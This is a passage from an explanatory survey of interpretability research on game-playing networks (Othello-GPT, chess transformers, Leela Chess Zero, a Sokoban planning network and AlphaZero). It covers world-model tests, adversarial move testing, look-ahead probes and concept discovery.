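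| Emergent | No equally simple function recovers it from the output | Probably holds, since a set of legal moves doesn't reveal the whole board |
| Causal | The description predicts some aspect of the output, and editing it changes that aspect | Holds, since edits change the predicted moves |

The definition requires a readable description at some point in the network, but the earlier layers can produce it in any way, including with hundreds of rough local rules. A causal description also doesn't have to be the only influence on the output. It is "causally complete" only if it fully determines the output, and the late-game shortcuts suggest that Othello-GPT's board doesn't. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that the network has an internal world model and also uses a variety of brittle heuristics.

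Their definition also allows for local world models, which hold only in some situations. An investigator should therefore report where a probe and its edits work, not just their average success. The definition is deliberately limited to the present state, so it doesn't require the network to represent what a move would do.

### Two routes to the same board

Testing a network's outputs can reveal inconsistencies that a probe would miss. Suppose two different openings lead to the same Othello board with the same player to move. The same continuations are legal after both openings, so a network that tracks the board perfectly should accept the same ones. If two openings lead to different boards, the network should accept some continuations after one opening that it rejects after the other.

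Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, built their tests on these two requirements because next-move accuracy can be misleading. In their example, players drop discs into a Connect Four board with seven columns and 1,000 rows until every column is full. A program that ignores the position and picks a column at random still makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because a move is illegal only when the chosen column is full.

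The testers compared two versions of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and the other on games from human championships. They counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave each of its moves a probability above 1%. For the last three rows, the network continued the games while the testers replaced some of its moves with random legal ones.

| Test | Trained on random games | Trained on championship games |
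|---|---|---|
| Same board: accepts the same continuations | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Different boards: share of its distinctions that are correct | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Different boards: share of real distinctions it makes | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Fully legal games, no moves replaced | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fully legal games, 1% of moves replaced | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Fully legal games, 10% of moves replaced | 0.97 | 0.05 |

The zero in the first row is less serious than it looks. A network that predicts human moves should give a low probability to legal moves that good players avoid, and the order of the opening moves may help predict how the players will continue. The test is also strict, since one mismatch in 30 sampled continuations counts as failure for that pair of openings.

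Replacing moves avoids this objection because the network then makes illegal moves itself. If each of 60 moves has a 1% chance of being replaced, about 45% of games contain at least one replacement. Since 34% of the championship network's games became illegal, roughly three-quarters of the games with a replacement must have become illegal. A single unexpected legal move was often enough to make the network play an illegal one.

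Vafa and colleagues say that the older measures rated the two networks similarly, but the original figures were worse for the championship network. Its first choice was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the other network, and the best probe misclassified 9.4% of its squares, compared with 1.7%.

This comparison doesn't show whether random games teach the rules better than expert games do. Li and colleagues had only about 112,000 championship games for training, and the network trained on random games learned from nearly 180 times as many. Its advantage could come from the larger number of games, from the more unusual positions that random games visit, or from both.

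### An opponent that provokes illegal moves

Replacing moves at random still leaves it to chance whether a game reaches a weak spot. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, used opponents that search for one. They call a network sound if

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal sequence of moves s that has a legal continuation,

where m(s) is the network's choice and W(s) is the set of legal continuations. One illegal reply to legal play disproves soundness, but no number of legal replies can prove it. The standard concerns only the rules, so a sound network could still play terribly.

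The researchers trained 24 chess networks of 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six sets of games and four training methods. Three sets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games. The others contained 500,000 high-quality human games, 8 million games in which Stockfish played White, and 16 million human games from Lichess. One method trained the network to predict the next move in the record, and another trained it to predict the probability distribution over all legal moves. The other two methods matched these but also trained the network to report the board state.

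The opponent played White and made only legal moves. The strongest kind looked at each legal move *a* and chose the one with the highest value of

max over illegal replies *r* of M(r | s, a),

where M is the probability that the network gives to a reply. If the likeliest illegal reply had a probability of 2% after one move and 30% after another, the opponent would play the second. Each network faced each opponent from 1,000 openings taken from its own training games and always made its most probable move. The table shows how often the opponent succeeded against three networks that had learned only to predict the next move. Some figures for the Lichess network are approximate because they come from published differences.

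| Opponent's move | 500,000 random games | 10 million random games | 16 million Lichess games | Lichess network, after 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to bring an illegal reply | 99.6% | 97.2% | about 39% | 86.4% |
| Most misleading to the board probe | 88.6% | 54.1% | about 6% | 24.5% |
| Least expected by the network | 94.6% | 51.6% | about 7% | 37.4% |
| Random | 95.4% | 67.3% | 10.7% | 49.5% |
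| Most expected by the network | 41.9% | 17.2% | 28.7% | 35.1% |

None of the 24 networks was sound. In ordinary test games, the two networks with the most training data chose legal moves 99.86% and 99.85% of the time, so that measure barely reflected the difference between them. A rate of 99.86% is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a network making 50 moves at that rate will break the rules in about 7% of games, even without an adversary.

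The last column explains much of the Lichess network's apparent strength. Human games follow familiar lines of play, and the network's own replies help keep the game within them. Starting games after 60 random legal moves, 30 by each side, removed this protection. Mészáros and colleagues measured move legality on unusual boards without an opponent trying to provoke errors.

These results also help answer the question the Othello comparison left open. Training on more games made the networks harder to beat, whatever the kind of game. When each network was trained on 500,000 games, a random opponent succeeded 82.3% of the time against the one trained on human games and 95.4% of the time against the one trained on random games. Training on random games therefore doesn't always make a network harder to beat, at least when each network starts from openings like those in its own training.

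### What counts as a forced error

An opponent's success rate combines several kinds of failure. Balogh and Jelasity counted a success when the network made an illegal move, but also when it ended the game too early. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, the strongest opponent forced an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a false ending in 50.2%, even though none of the training games had ended in a resignation or an agreed draw. Both errors break the rules, but a false ending is weaker evidence that the network is tracking the pieces incorrectly.

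Game length can also distort success rates. Training games had at most 150 moves, and many networks, especially those that had learned to predict all legal moves, failed suddenly once play went beyond that. On the Lichess data, a random opponent succeeded against one of these networks 91.4% of the time, compared with 10.7% for the network that had learned to predict only the next move. But the first network's games lasted 132 moves on average, compared with 50 for the second. The first network may have failed mainly because the games were longer than any it had seen, rather than because it had learned all the legal moves, as the success rates alone might suggest. Investigators should therefore record the type of error and the move at which it happened.

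### Whether the chess networks used the board

Linear probes could read the board from many of these chess networks with high accuracy, but Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of the networks this board representation had no causal role in the choice of move. One reason is that the opponent designed to mislead the probe often succeeded, yet was one of the weakest at provoking errors. Another is that the illegal moves it did provoke were usually illegal on the probe's board too. For the network trained on 10 million random games, only 14.4% of these moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read. In most of the other cases, the network made an illegal move even though the probe could read the information needed to avoid it.

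Training a network to output the board state didn't help either. For the same set of games, this raised the probe's accuracy on occupied squares from 88% to almost 100%, but the strongest opponent's success rate hardly changed (97.2% to 97.6%). Balogh and Jelasity also calculated which changes to the final activations would most improve the probe's reading and which would most improve the predicted move. In all 24 networks, these changes were almost at right angles, so improving the reading would do little for the move, and vice versa.

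This is good evidence against treating an accurate probe as proof that a network follows the rules. It is weaker evidence that the networks don't use a board at all, because these probes read only the last layer. A network could use the board in its middle layers to select a move and still carry an unused copy to the last layer. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues edited the board state at several layers of Othello-GPT, but Balogh and Jelasity did not edit it in their networks. Editing it at earlier layers would be a more direct test, as would copying activations from one game position into another, which researchers have done to test chess networks for look-ahead.

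### Detecting an illegal move from the activations

If an illegal move changes a network's activations in a recognisable way, a monitor might catch it without a copy of the rules. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) tested this on Othello-GPT in *From States to Dynamics*. They sorted illegal moves into those on occupied squares, those that trap no discs, and those that would have been legal for the other player.

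The network's most probable move is almost always legal, but the network also assigns some probability to illegal moves. Their total probability stays low for most of the game and reaches 7.1% near the end. A program that samples moves from these probabilities would therefore break the rules more often than one that always plays the most probable move.

The detector measures how far the activations after layer 5, written z, shift with each move:

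d_t = ‖z_t − z_(t−1)‖.

It compares this distance with the average μ_t and spread σ_t at the same point in 2,000 legal games, and reverses the sign so that an unusually short step gets a high value:

g_t = −(d_t − μ_t) / σ_t.

The final score is the average of g over the current move and the next three, minus its average over the previous four moves. A high score means the steps became shorter from that move onwards. Because the score uses the next three moves, the detector can only identify a violation once they have been played.

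The usual measure of such a detector is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move scores higher than a randomly chosen legal one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The detector reached about 0.68 overall, with 0.76 for moves that trap no discs and 0.60 for moves on occupied squares. Cao and colleagues then applied it to the output of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned collection. The best of the eight types they tried raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75.

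A detector with an AUROC of 0.75 is still far from a usable alarm. If the scores of legal and illegal moves follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half the illegal moves would also flag about 17% of the legal ones. If one move in 100 were illegal, there would be about 34 false alarms for every illegal move caught.

Cao and colleagues also trained probes with labelled examples, and these separated legal from illegal moves accurately, so layer 5 does contain information about legality. They did not edit the activations to see whether illegal moves became more or less likely, so they have not shown that the network uses this information. They also have not shown that the shorter steps are a response to a broken rule. An illegal move also creates a sequence unlike any in the training games, and the detector may be responding to that. One control would be to run the detector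 on legal sequences that are just as unfamiliar to the network. High scores on those sequences would show that it detects unfamiliar games rather than illegal moves specifically.

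## Testing whether a network looks ahead or relies on learned habits

A network that represents the current board accurately may or may not look ahead when it chooses a move. Looking ahead means using information about future moves to choose the current one, within the network's own computation rather than through an external search. A network that doesn't look ahead may rely on heuristics that link features of the board directly to moves. In chess, for example, a knight that attacks two pieces at once often wins one of them, so a network can learn to play such moves from the pattern alone, without representing the capture that follows.

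A network could play well either by looking ahead or by relying on learned habits, so strong play alone doesn't show which it does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that Leela Chess Zero's network reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess without search, but a large enough collection of heuristics might reach the same rating.

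Saying that a network looks ahead is a weaker claim than saying that it searches. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best. A network could look ahead along one sequence of moves without comparing it with any other, which would not count as search.

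The methods for detecting look-ahead support claims of different strength:

| Claim | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Information about future moves is present | Read the moves from the activations with a probe | The network may not use it |
| The network uses it | Alter or delete it and measure the change in the present move's probability | Something else may have more influence on the final choice |
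| It is decisive | Change it and check whether the network makes the move that the change predicts | The result may hold only in the positions tested |
| The same method works in new conditions | Repeat the tests with longer lines or larger boards | It may fail beyond the range tested |

### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation of at least three moves, counting each player's turn as one move. They discarded puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, because heuristics might be enough to solve those. They also discarded puzzles that Leela itself failed, because they wouldn't have known which continuation to look for inside the network. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

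In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. A network that looks ahead should hold important information about h4 before it plays the knight move. Researchers can check this because Leela's network has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares.

The check uses activation patching, the kind of swap that Mini and colleagues made in the maze network, but for one square at a time:

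1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the right move.
2. Run it on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece added or removed.
3. Run it on the puzzle again, but replace the activations of one square at one layer with those from the altered board.
4. Measure how far the probability of the right move falls.

The choice of altered board matters because a drastic change would affect almost everything in the network. Jenner and colleagues generated many small changes and kept those that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. This focused the test on whatever Leela could do that the weaker network could not.

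The effect is the reduction in the log odds of the right move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The control was the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any square other than the altered one and the landing squares of the first and third moves. It averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

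Information about the third move also has to reach the part of the network that chooses the first. Leela's network moves information between squares with attention heads, each of which assigns a weight to each of the 4,096 (64 × 64) pairs of squares. One head, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). Jenner and colleagues set that single weight to zero, an intervention called ablation. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Ablating the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

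Other heads follow how a particular piece moves. In puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues blocked these heads from carrying information out of the third move's landing square. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked only the rook heads. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, whereas blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests the network uses these heads to compute what the piece would do after arriving there.

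A probe given the first move's landing square identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

Together, these tests are good evidence that Leela's network represents future moves and uses them. The 92% figure comes from difficult puzzles that the network had solved, so it doesn't estimate how often the network looks ahead. The selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, and the effects were weaker in the selected puzzles where it did not. Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle, so their results don't show whether the network compares alternatives.

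### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh move they did only somewhat better than on a random network.

The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. Head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's landing square and the player's next move went elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. This could mean the network has separate habits for separate tactical patterns. But Cruz found signs that L12H12 responds to the same pattern whether it occurs in moves one to three or three to five, as a reusable method would.

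Cruz also tested whether the network compares lines, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network favour the first move of the other. This is some evidence of search, but Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network that had learned many patterns such as "sacrifice on g6, then mate on h4" would also need activations for h4. Cruz suggests testing positions absent from the training data, or chess with slightly different rules, where stored patterns would help less.

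### When the last layer overrides the solution

Jenner and colleagues examined only puzzles that Leela solved. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined failures and found that the same look-ahead can operate while the network chooses another move.

They first worked out which move the network would choose after each of its 15 layers. To read a move from an early layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and passed the result to the ordinary policy head. Unlike a probe, this method needs no training, so it can't learn the answers itself. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose from 609 after the first layer to 1,670 after the fourteenth and 2,268 for the complete network.

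Sandmann and colleagues then collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which Leela's network ranked the right move first at some intermediate layer but not in its final output. As in the earlier study, the first move had to be difficult for a weaker network. Leela's network also had to be able to play the continuation, giving each later winning move a probability above 50% once play reached it.

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step. It lost that rank only in the feed-forward step that follows, which processes each square separately. This counts against the objection that some early layers find the solution by luck because they play badly and keep changing their preferred move.

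Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Deleting the single weight in L12H12 lowered the right move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Look-ahead was evidently still contributing to the right move's probability, even though that probability was low to begin with.

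A stricter test used forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the right move ranked first at the fourteenth layer. Deleting the same weight removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them. In those cases, the fourteenth layer's choice depended on information from look-ahead, but the last layer overrode that choice.

In one puzzle, Black can win a large amount of material by sacrificing a rook on g4. The sacrifice had a probability of 88% at layer 10 and 61% at layer 14, but only 12% in the final output. Two safer rook moves, which lead to a roughly equal position, ended with higher probabilities.

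In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the right move above the position after the network's choice. Sandmann and colleagues got these evaluations by running the network again on the position after each move, which amounts to a one-move search, so the result doesn't prove that the value head had already found the solution when the network chose its move. In the rook puzzle, the value head gave Black a 4.5% chance of winning before the sacrifice and 97.9% after it. The value head was as wrong as the policy head before the rook moved, and evaluated the winning position correctly only afterwards.

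### Steering against safe play

Of the puzzles with forgotten solutions, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the right move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a general preference for safe moves, which is useful in most games but wrong in these positions.

To measure the preference at each layer, they used formulas from an old version of Stockfish that score features such as king safety and threats. If π(m) is the layer's probability for move m and c is the score for a feature, the layer's preference for that feature is

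Σ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)],

summed over all legal moves. A layer that gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 10 has a preference of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11. The early and middle layers tended to favour attacking the opponent's king and creating threats, while the later ones gave more weight to safety.

This only shows a correlation, so the researchers also changed the preference by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the activations:

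h′ = h + α · s · g.

Here h is the list of activations, g is the direction that most increases the preference, s is the average size of the activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. The direction g comes from ordinary positions, not puzzles. With α = −0.5 at the fourteenth layer, the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats and solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Random directions helped much less.

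The recovery rate is strong evidence that a preference for safety contributes to these failures. It is weaker evidence that each recovered move came from look-ahead, because puzzle solutions are often aggressive and any steering towards aggression should help find them. The same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had previously solved. A more direct test would be to delete the look-ahead weight in L12H12 while steering the network. If the recovered moves disappeared, they must have come from look-ahead.

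Sandmann and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the network's answers to the forgotten puzzles simply matched its training target. When they ran the training search on these puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average. The policy head is trained to match these visit shares, so if these positions had come up in training, the network would have been trained toward the correct move.

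The last layer adds about 600 rating points in the tournament, so removing it would not be a sensible repair. It does harm in a particular kind of position, so average strength hides the problem. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran the causal tests on only one, and they don't yet know how the network implements its preference for safety.

The results show that a network can contain a sound algorithm that influences its output without determining the move. Investigators who find look-ahead therefore can't assume that it determines the network's moves, nor can they conclude from a bad move that look-ahead is missing.

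### Reading and changing plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The network in these experiments, called DRC, has three layers with memory that run three times before each action. It learns from reward alone, without a separate model of the game's rules. It solves more levels if it has extra time before its first action. This suggests planning, but the improvement could also come from heuristics that need several passes to finish.

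In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the raw board. When the agent had to wait five steps, the plans read by the probes became steadily more accurate.

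To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and its vector for a direction of travel at the start of the long one. When they edited the third layer, the agent took the long route and still solved the level in 98.8% of cases. Random vectors of the same size had this effect 27.8% of the time, so some of the success might come from disturbing the network. Edits to a box's route succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random vectors.

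The edits specified only part of the long route, so the agent must have worked out the rest. But the 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is less direct, because it consists mainly of examples in which the probe's reading switched from a blocked route to a workable one.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tested a similar network on a standard set of hard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. Editing the activations changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. That figure rises to 82.5% if success with any one of the three alternative directions is enough. A probe for the agent's own movements also predicted fairly well, but edits based on it worked only 7.1% of the time.

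*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later offered an explanation for low scores like the one on that last test. The parts of the network that represent the agent's path affect its next action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the average also included steps when it was. Someone who had run only that test might have wrongly concluded that the network ignores its plan for the agent.

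The agent also sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, which looks like a fault because every step lowers its score. In the 2024 experiments, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plans they could read from the network improved faster during these circles than at other times. Making the agent wait six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles. The network had apparently learned to walk around to gain time for its calculation.

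### How the network extends a path

The 2025 study traced the calculation through the network's weights. Like the maze network, this one has channels laid over the level. Of its 96 channels, 59 represent future paths, often with separate channels for each direction. The network builds a plan in four steps:

1. It activates squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. At each pass, it extends these activations by one square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights that do this favour straight lines over turns.
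3. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced it by 41.3%. To test the third step, they made the negative activations positive. This stopped the network from erasing the neighbouring part of the path in 85.1% of cases for the distant-move channels and 48.9% for the near-move channels.

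The 2024 study found no sign that the network compares the values of complete plans, though with low confidence. The competition between paths is closer to search, but it doesn't measure their length. A short path usually wins because its two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues set up a level with paths of 7 and 13 squares and filled in all but the last two squares of each. The network chose the longer path. Its preference for short routes is therefore a heuristic within the planning method, and it works because both paths normally start empty.

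### Where the plans fade

The network trained only on 10 × 10 levels, and its output stage can't accept larger ones. For the 2024 experiments, the researchers replaced that stage with small probes that read the next action. The probes matched the original network's choice 77.9% of the time. The modified network solved 221 of 486 levels that were 10 × 10 or smaller and 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because many of the larger levels also had more boxes.

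A simpler test used a single long corridor that zigzags across the level. The network solved every version up to 15 × 15 but failed at 16 × 16 and above, even with extra computation time. A longer corridor requires no new kind of decision, so the policy is brittle by this test.

The network failed on large levels because activations in its path channels weakened as the path grew, and the plan faded after about 10 to 15 squares. It had rarely needed longer paths during training, so its weights were only strong enough for short ones. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2, the network could solve zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25 without further training.

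The method is sound but contains a number that suits only the original conditions, like the rule "leave a multiple of 4" in the pile game. In the network, increasing the number does not always help. With a factor of 1.4 on one 40 × 40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and could no longer backtrack, while activations elsewhere changed erratically at every step.

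## Telling an unfamiliar but sound strategy from a brittle one

Taufeeque and colleagues found that walking in a circle gave the Sokoban network time to plan, although the behavior had looked like a fault. A move that people can't explain may be an error, a shortcut that has worked so far, or the product of knowledge that people lack.

The best-known example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which surprised both Lee and the commentators. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes the move as exceptionally strong and as an example of knowledge unique to machines. AlphaGo's win alone doesn't show that this is right, because both players made many other moves that could have decided the game, and Lee may not have found the best replies. A better test would play out the position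 before move 37 many times, both with that move and with the one professionals expected, against an opponent that searches for a refutation. Even a good result would be evidence about only one move. KataGo also wins nearly all its games, and its estimated chance of winning is just as high when it misjudges a ring-shaped group.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

One way to begin is to check how much of a network's knowledge people already share. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues did this by writing chess concepts as formulas, such as one that gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They trained linear probes on AlphaZero's activations to predict the values of 116 formulas of their own and the components of Stockfish 8's evaluation, with the raw board and an untrained network as the usual controls.

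The probes detected many of the concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Their accuracy often stayed low for about the first 32,000 of a million training steps and then rose quickly. By 128,000 steps, the piece values that best predicted AlphaZero's value estimates were close to those chess players use.

McGrath and colleagues did not edit the activations, so these results are correlations and don't establish that the network relies on the concepts the probes found. For example, the probes could recover Stockfish's measure of material imbalance from the early layers but not from the last shared layer, and this measure contributed almost nothing to predictions of the value estimate. The network apparently computes something like it but makes little use of it.

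A mismatch with a human formula isn't necessarily the network's mistake. McGrath and colleagues trained a probe to predict Stockfish's total score from AlphaZero's network, then looked at the positions where the two differed most. In 12 of them the probe favoured White more than Stockfish's formula did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The formula leaves such captures to Stockfish's search, while AlphaZero's network seems to take them into account.

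Probing for known concepts can't find a concept that nobody has written down. For most concepts, probe accuracy stopped rising after about the tenth of the network's 20 blocks, so the later blocks must be choosing moves or computing something the probes didn't test for. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into recurring patterns without using labels, and most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained.

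In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a chess transformer with 270 million parameters. Early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but deeper layers did so with only 50–65%. They call the deeper representations "alien". That may be right, but a low score can also mean that the probe was trained to predict the wrong quantity, as the first linear probes of Othello-GPT were.

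### Finding concepts that have no name

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero without specifying them in advance. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that the network represents each one as a direction in its activations, which is a list with one weight per activation.

To find a direction, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a line that it considered worse. If the preferred line serves some purpose, such as making the pieces more active, the matching direction should score higher along that line at every step. The method therefore solves

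minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t up to T,

where v is the direction, z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the better and worse lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights with their signs ignored. Minimising this sum sets most weights to zero, so the direction depends on few activations. (A list of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version also needs a minimum gap between the two sides.)

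Suppose a layer had only two activations, with values of 2 and 5 on the better line and 4 and 3 on the worse one. A direction that uses only the second activation meets the condition, because 5 is more than 3, but one that uses only the first does not. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality reverses. Schut and colleagues also used worse lines that branched off later, and left out pairs of lines that the search rated about equally.

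The researchers started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. To choose which layers to study, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network, then counted the independent directions in the activations. AlphaZero's games produced more directions in layer 19 (8,269 against 7,857) and in the policy layer (6,771 against 6,544), although the raw boards were about equally varied. This shows that AlphaZero's games contain patterns that human games lack, but bad play could also add new patterns.

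Finding a direction is also weak evidence by itself. Layer 19 has up to 16,384 activations, and one position supplies far fewer comparisons, so some direction will usually fit by chance. Schut and colleagues expected many of their directions to describe a known concept or to apply to only one position, and used two filters to remove such directions.

### Teachability and novelty

The first filter asks whether another network can learn the concept from examples:

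1. Find other positions, called prototypes, where the direction also separates the better line from the worse one.
2. Take an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. It must choose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the test prototypes.
3. Train the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
4. Test it on the rest.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. As a control, Schut and colleagues trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those students improved much less. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student did as well on new prototypes as AlphaZero had after another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

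However, students taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions. The prototypes may have been more instructive in general, in which case the gain isn't specific to the concept. The published examples used a student from 16,000 steps into training. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik assessed AlphaZero at that stage for McGrath and colleagues and found that it still valued the pieces crudely, so such a student had plenty of ordinary chess left to learn. A stricter control would match the random positions to the prototypes for difficulty.

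The second filter is for novelty. Schut and colleagues extracted one set of basic directions from the activations in human games and another from those in AlphaZero's games. They then tried to rebuild each concept as a weighted sum of k directions from one set. The novelty score is

(error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games),

and a concept passed only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

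Neither filter tests whether the concept is correct. A mistake specific to AlphaZero would look novel, and a student that copied it would score perfectly, because the test measures agreement with the teacher.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of the concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held a world championship title. Each grandmaster first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

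| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 points |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 points |

(The published table gives the fourth grandmaster a gain of 6%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because with those rises and falls it can't be less than about 0.32 across 13 concepts. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still suggestive. But if each of the ten changed scores had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5% of the time.

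The larger problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group, so we can't tell whether the players improved because they learned the concepts or for some other reason. The researchers acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's answers may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. The puzzles also varied in difficulty. Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. A simple control would be to give each grandmaster some final puzzles based on a concept that only another grandmaster had studied. If scores rose just as much on those, the players would have learned something more general than the concept.

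Agreement with AlphaZero is also an imperfect measure of good chess. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the policy heads in a well-known opening where experts consider two replies about equally good. Two runs gave one reply, the Berlin defence, a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave it less than 8%. Scoring a player against a single run could therefore penalize an equally good move.

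In one puzzle the grandmasters studied, White can develop a bishop to e3, as one grandmaster did. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. Some moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, usually a poor exchange. Schut and colleagues report that White is then better if the pawn is on h6, because that leaves Black's king exposed, but is lost if the pawn isn't there. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

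### Predictive features and artefacts

Research on image recognition has produced a more general argument about features people can't understand. An adversarial example is an image with a tiny change, often invisible to people, that makes a network misclassify it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many of these mistakes come from real patterns that people don't notice. Researchers had long treated them as a sign that networks had memorised noise.

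In their definition, a feature f turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees, on average, after an opponent has made the worst change δ allowed:

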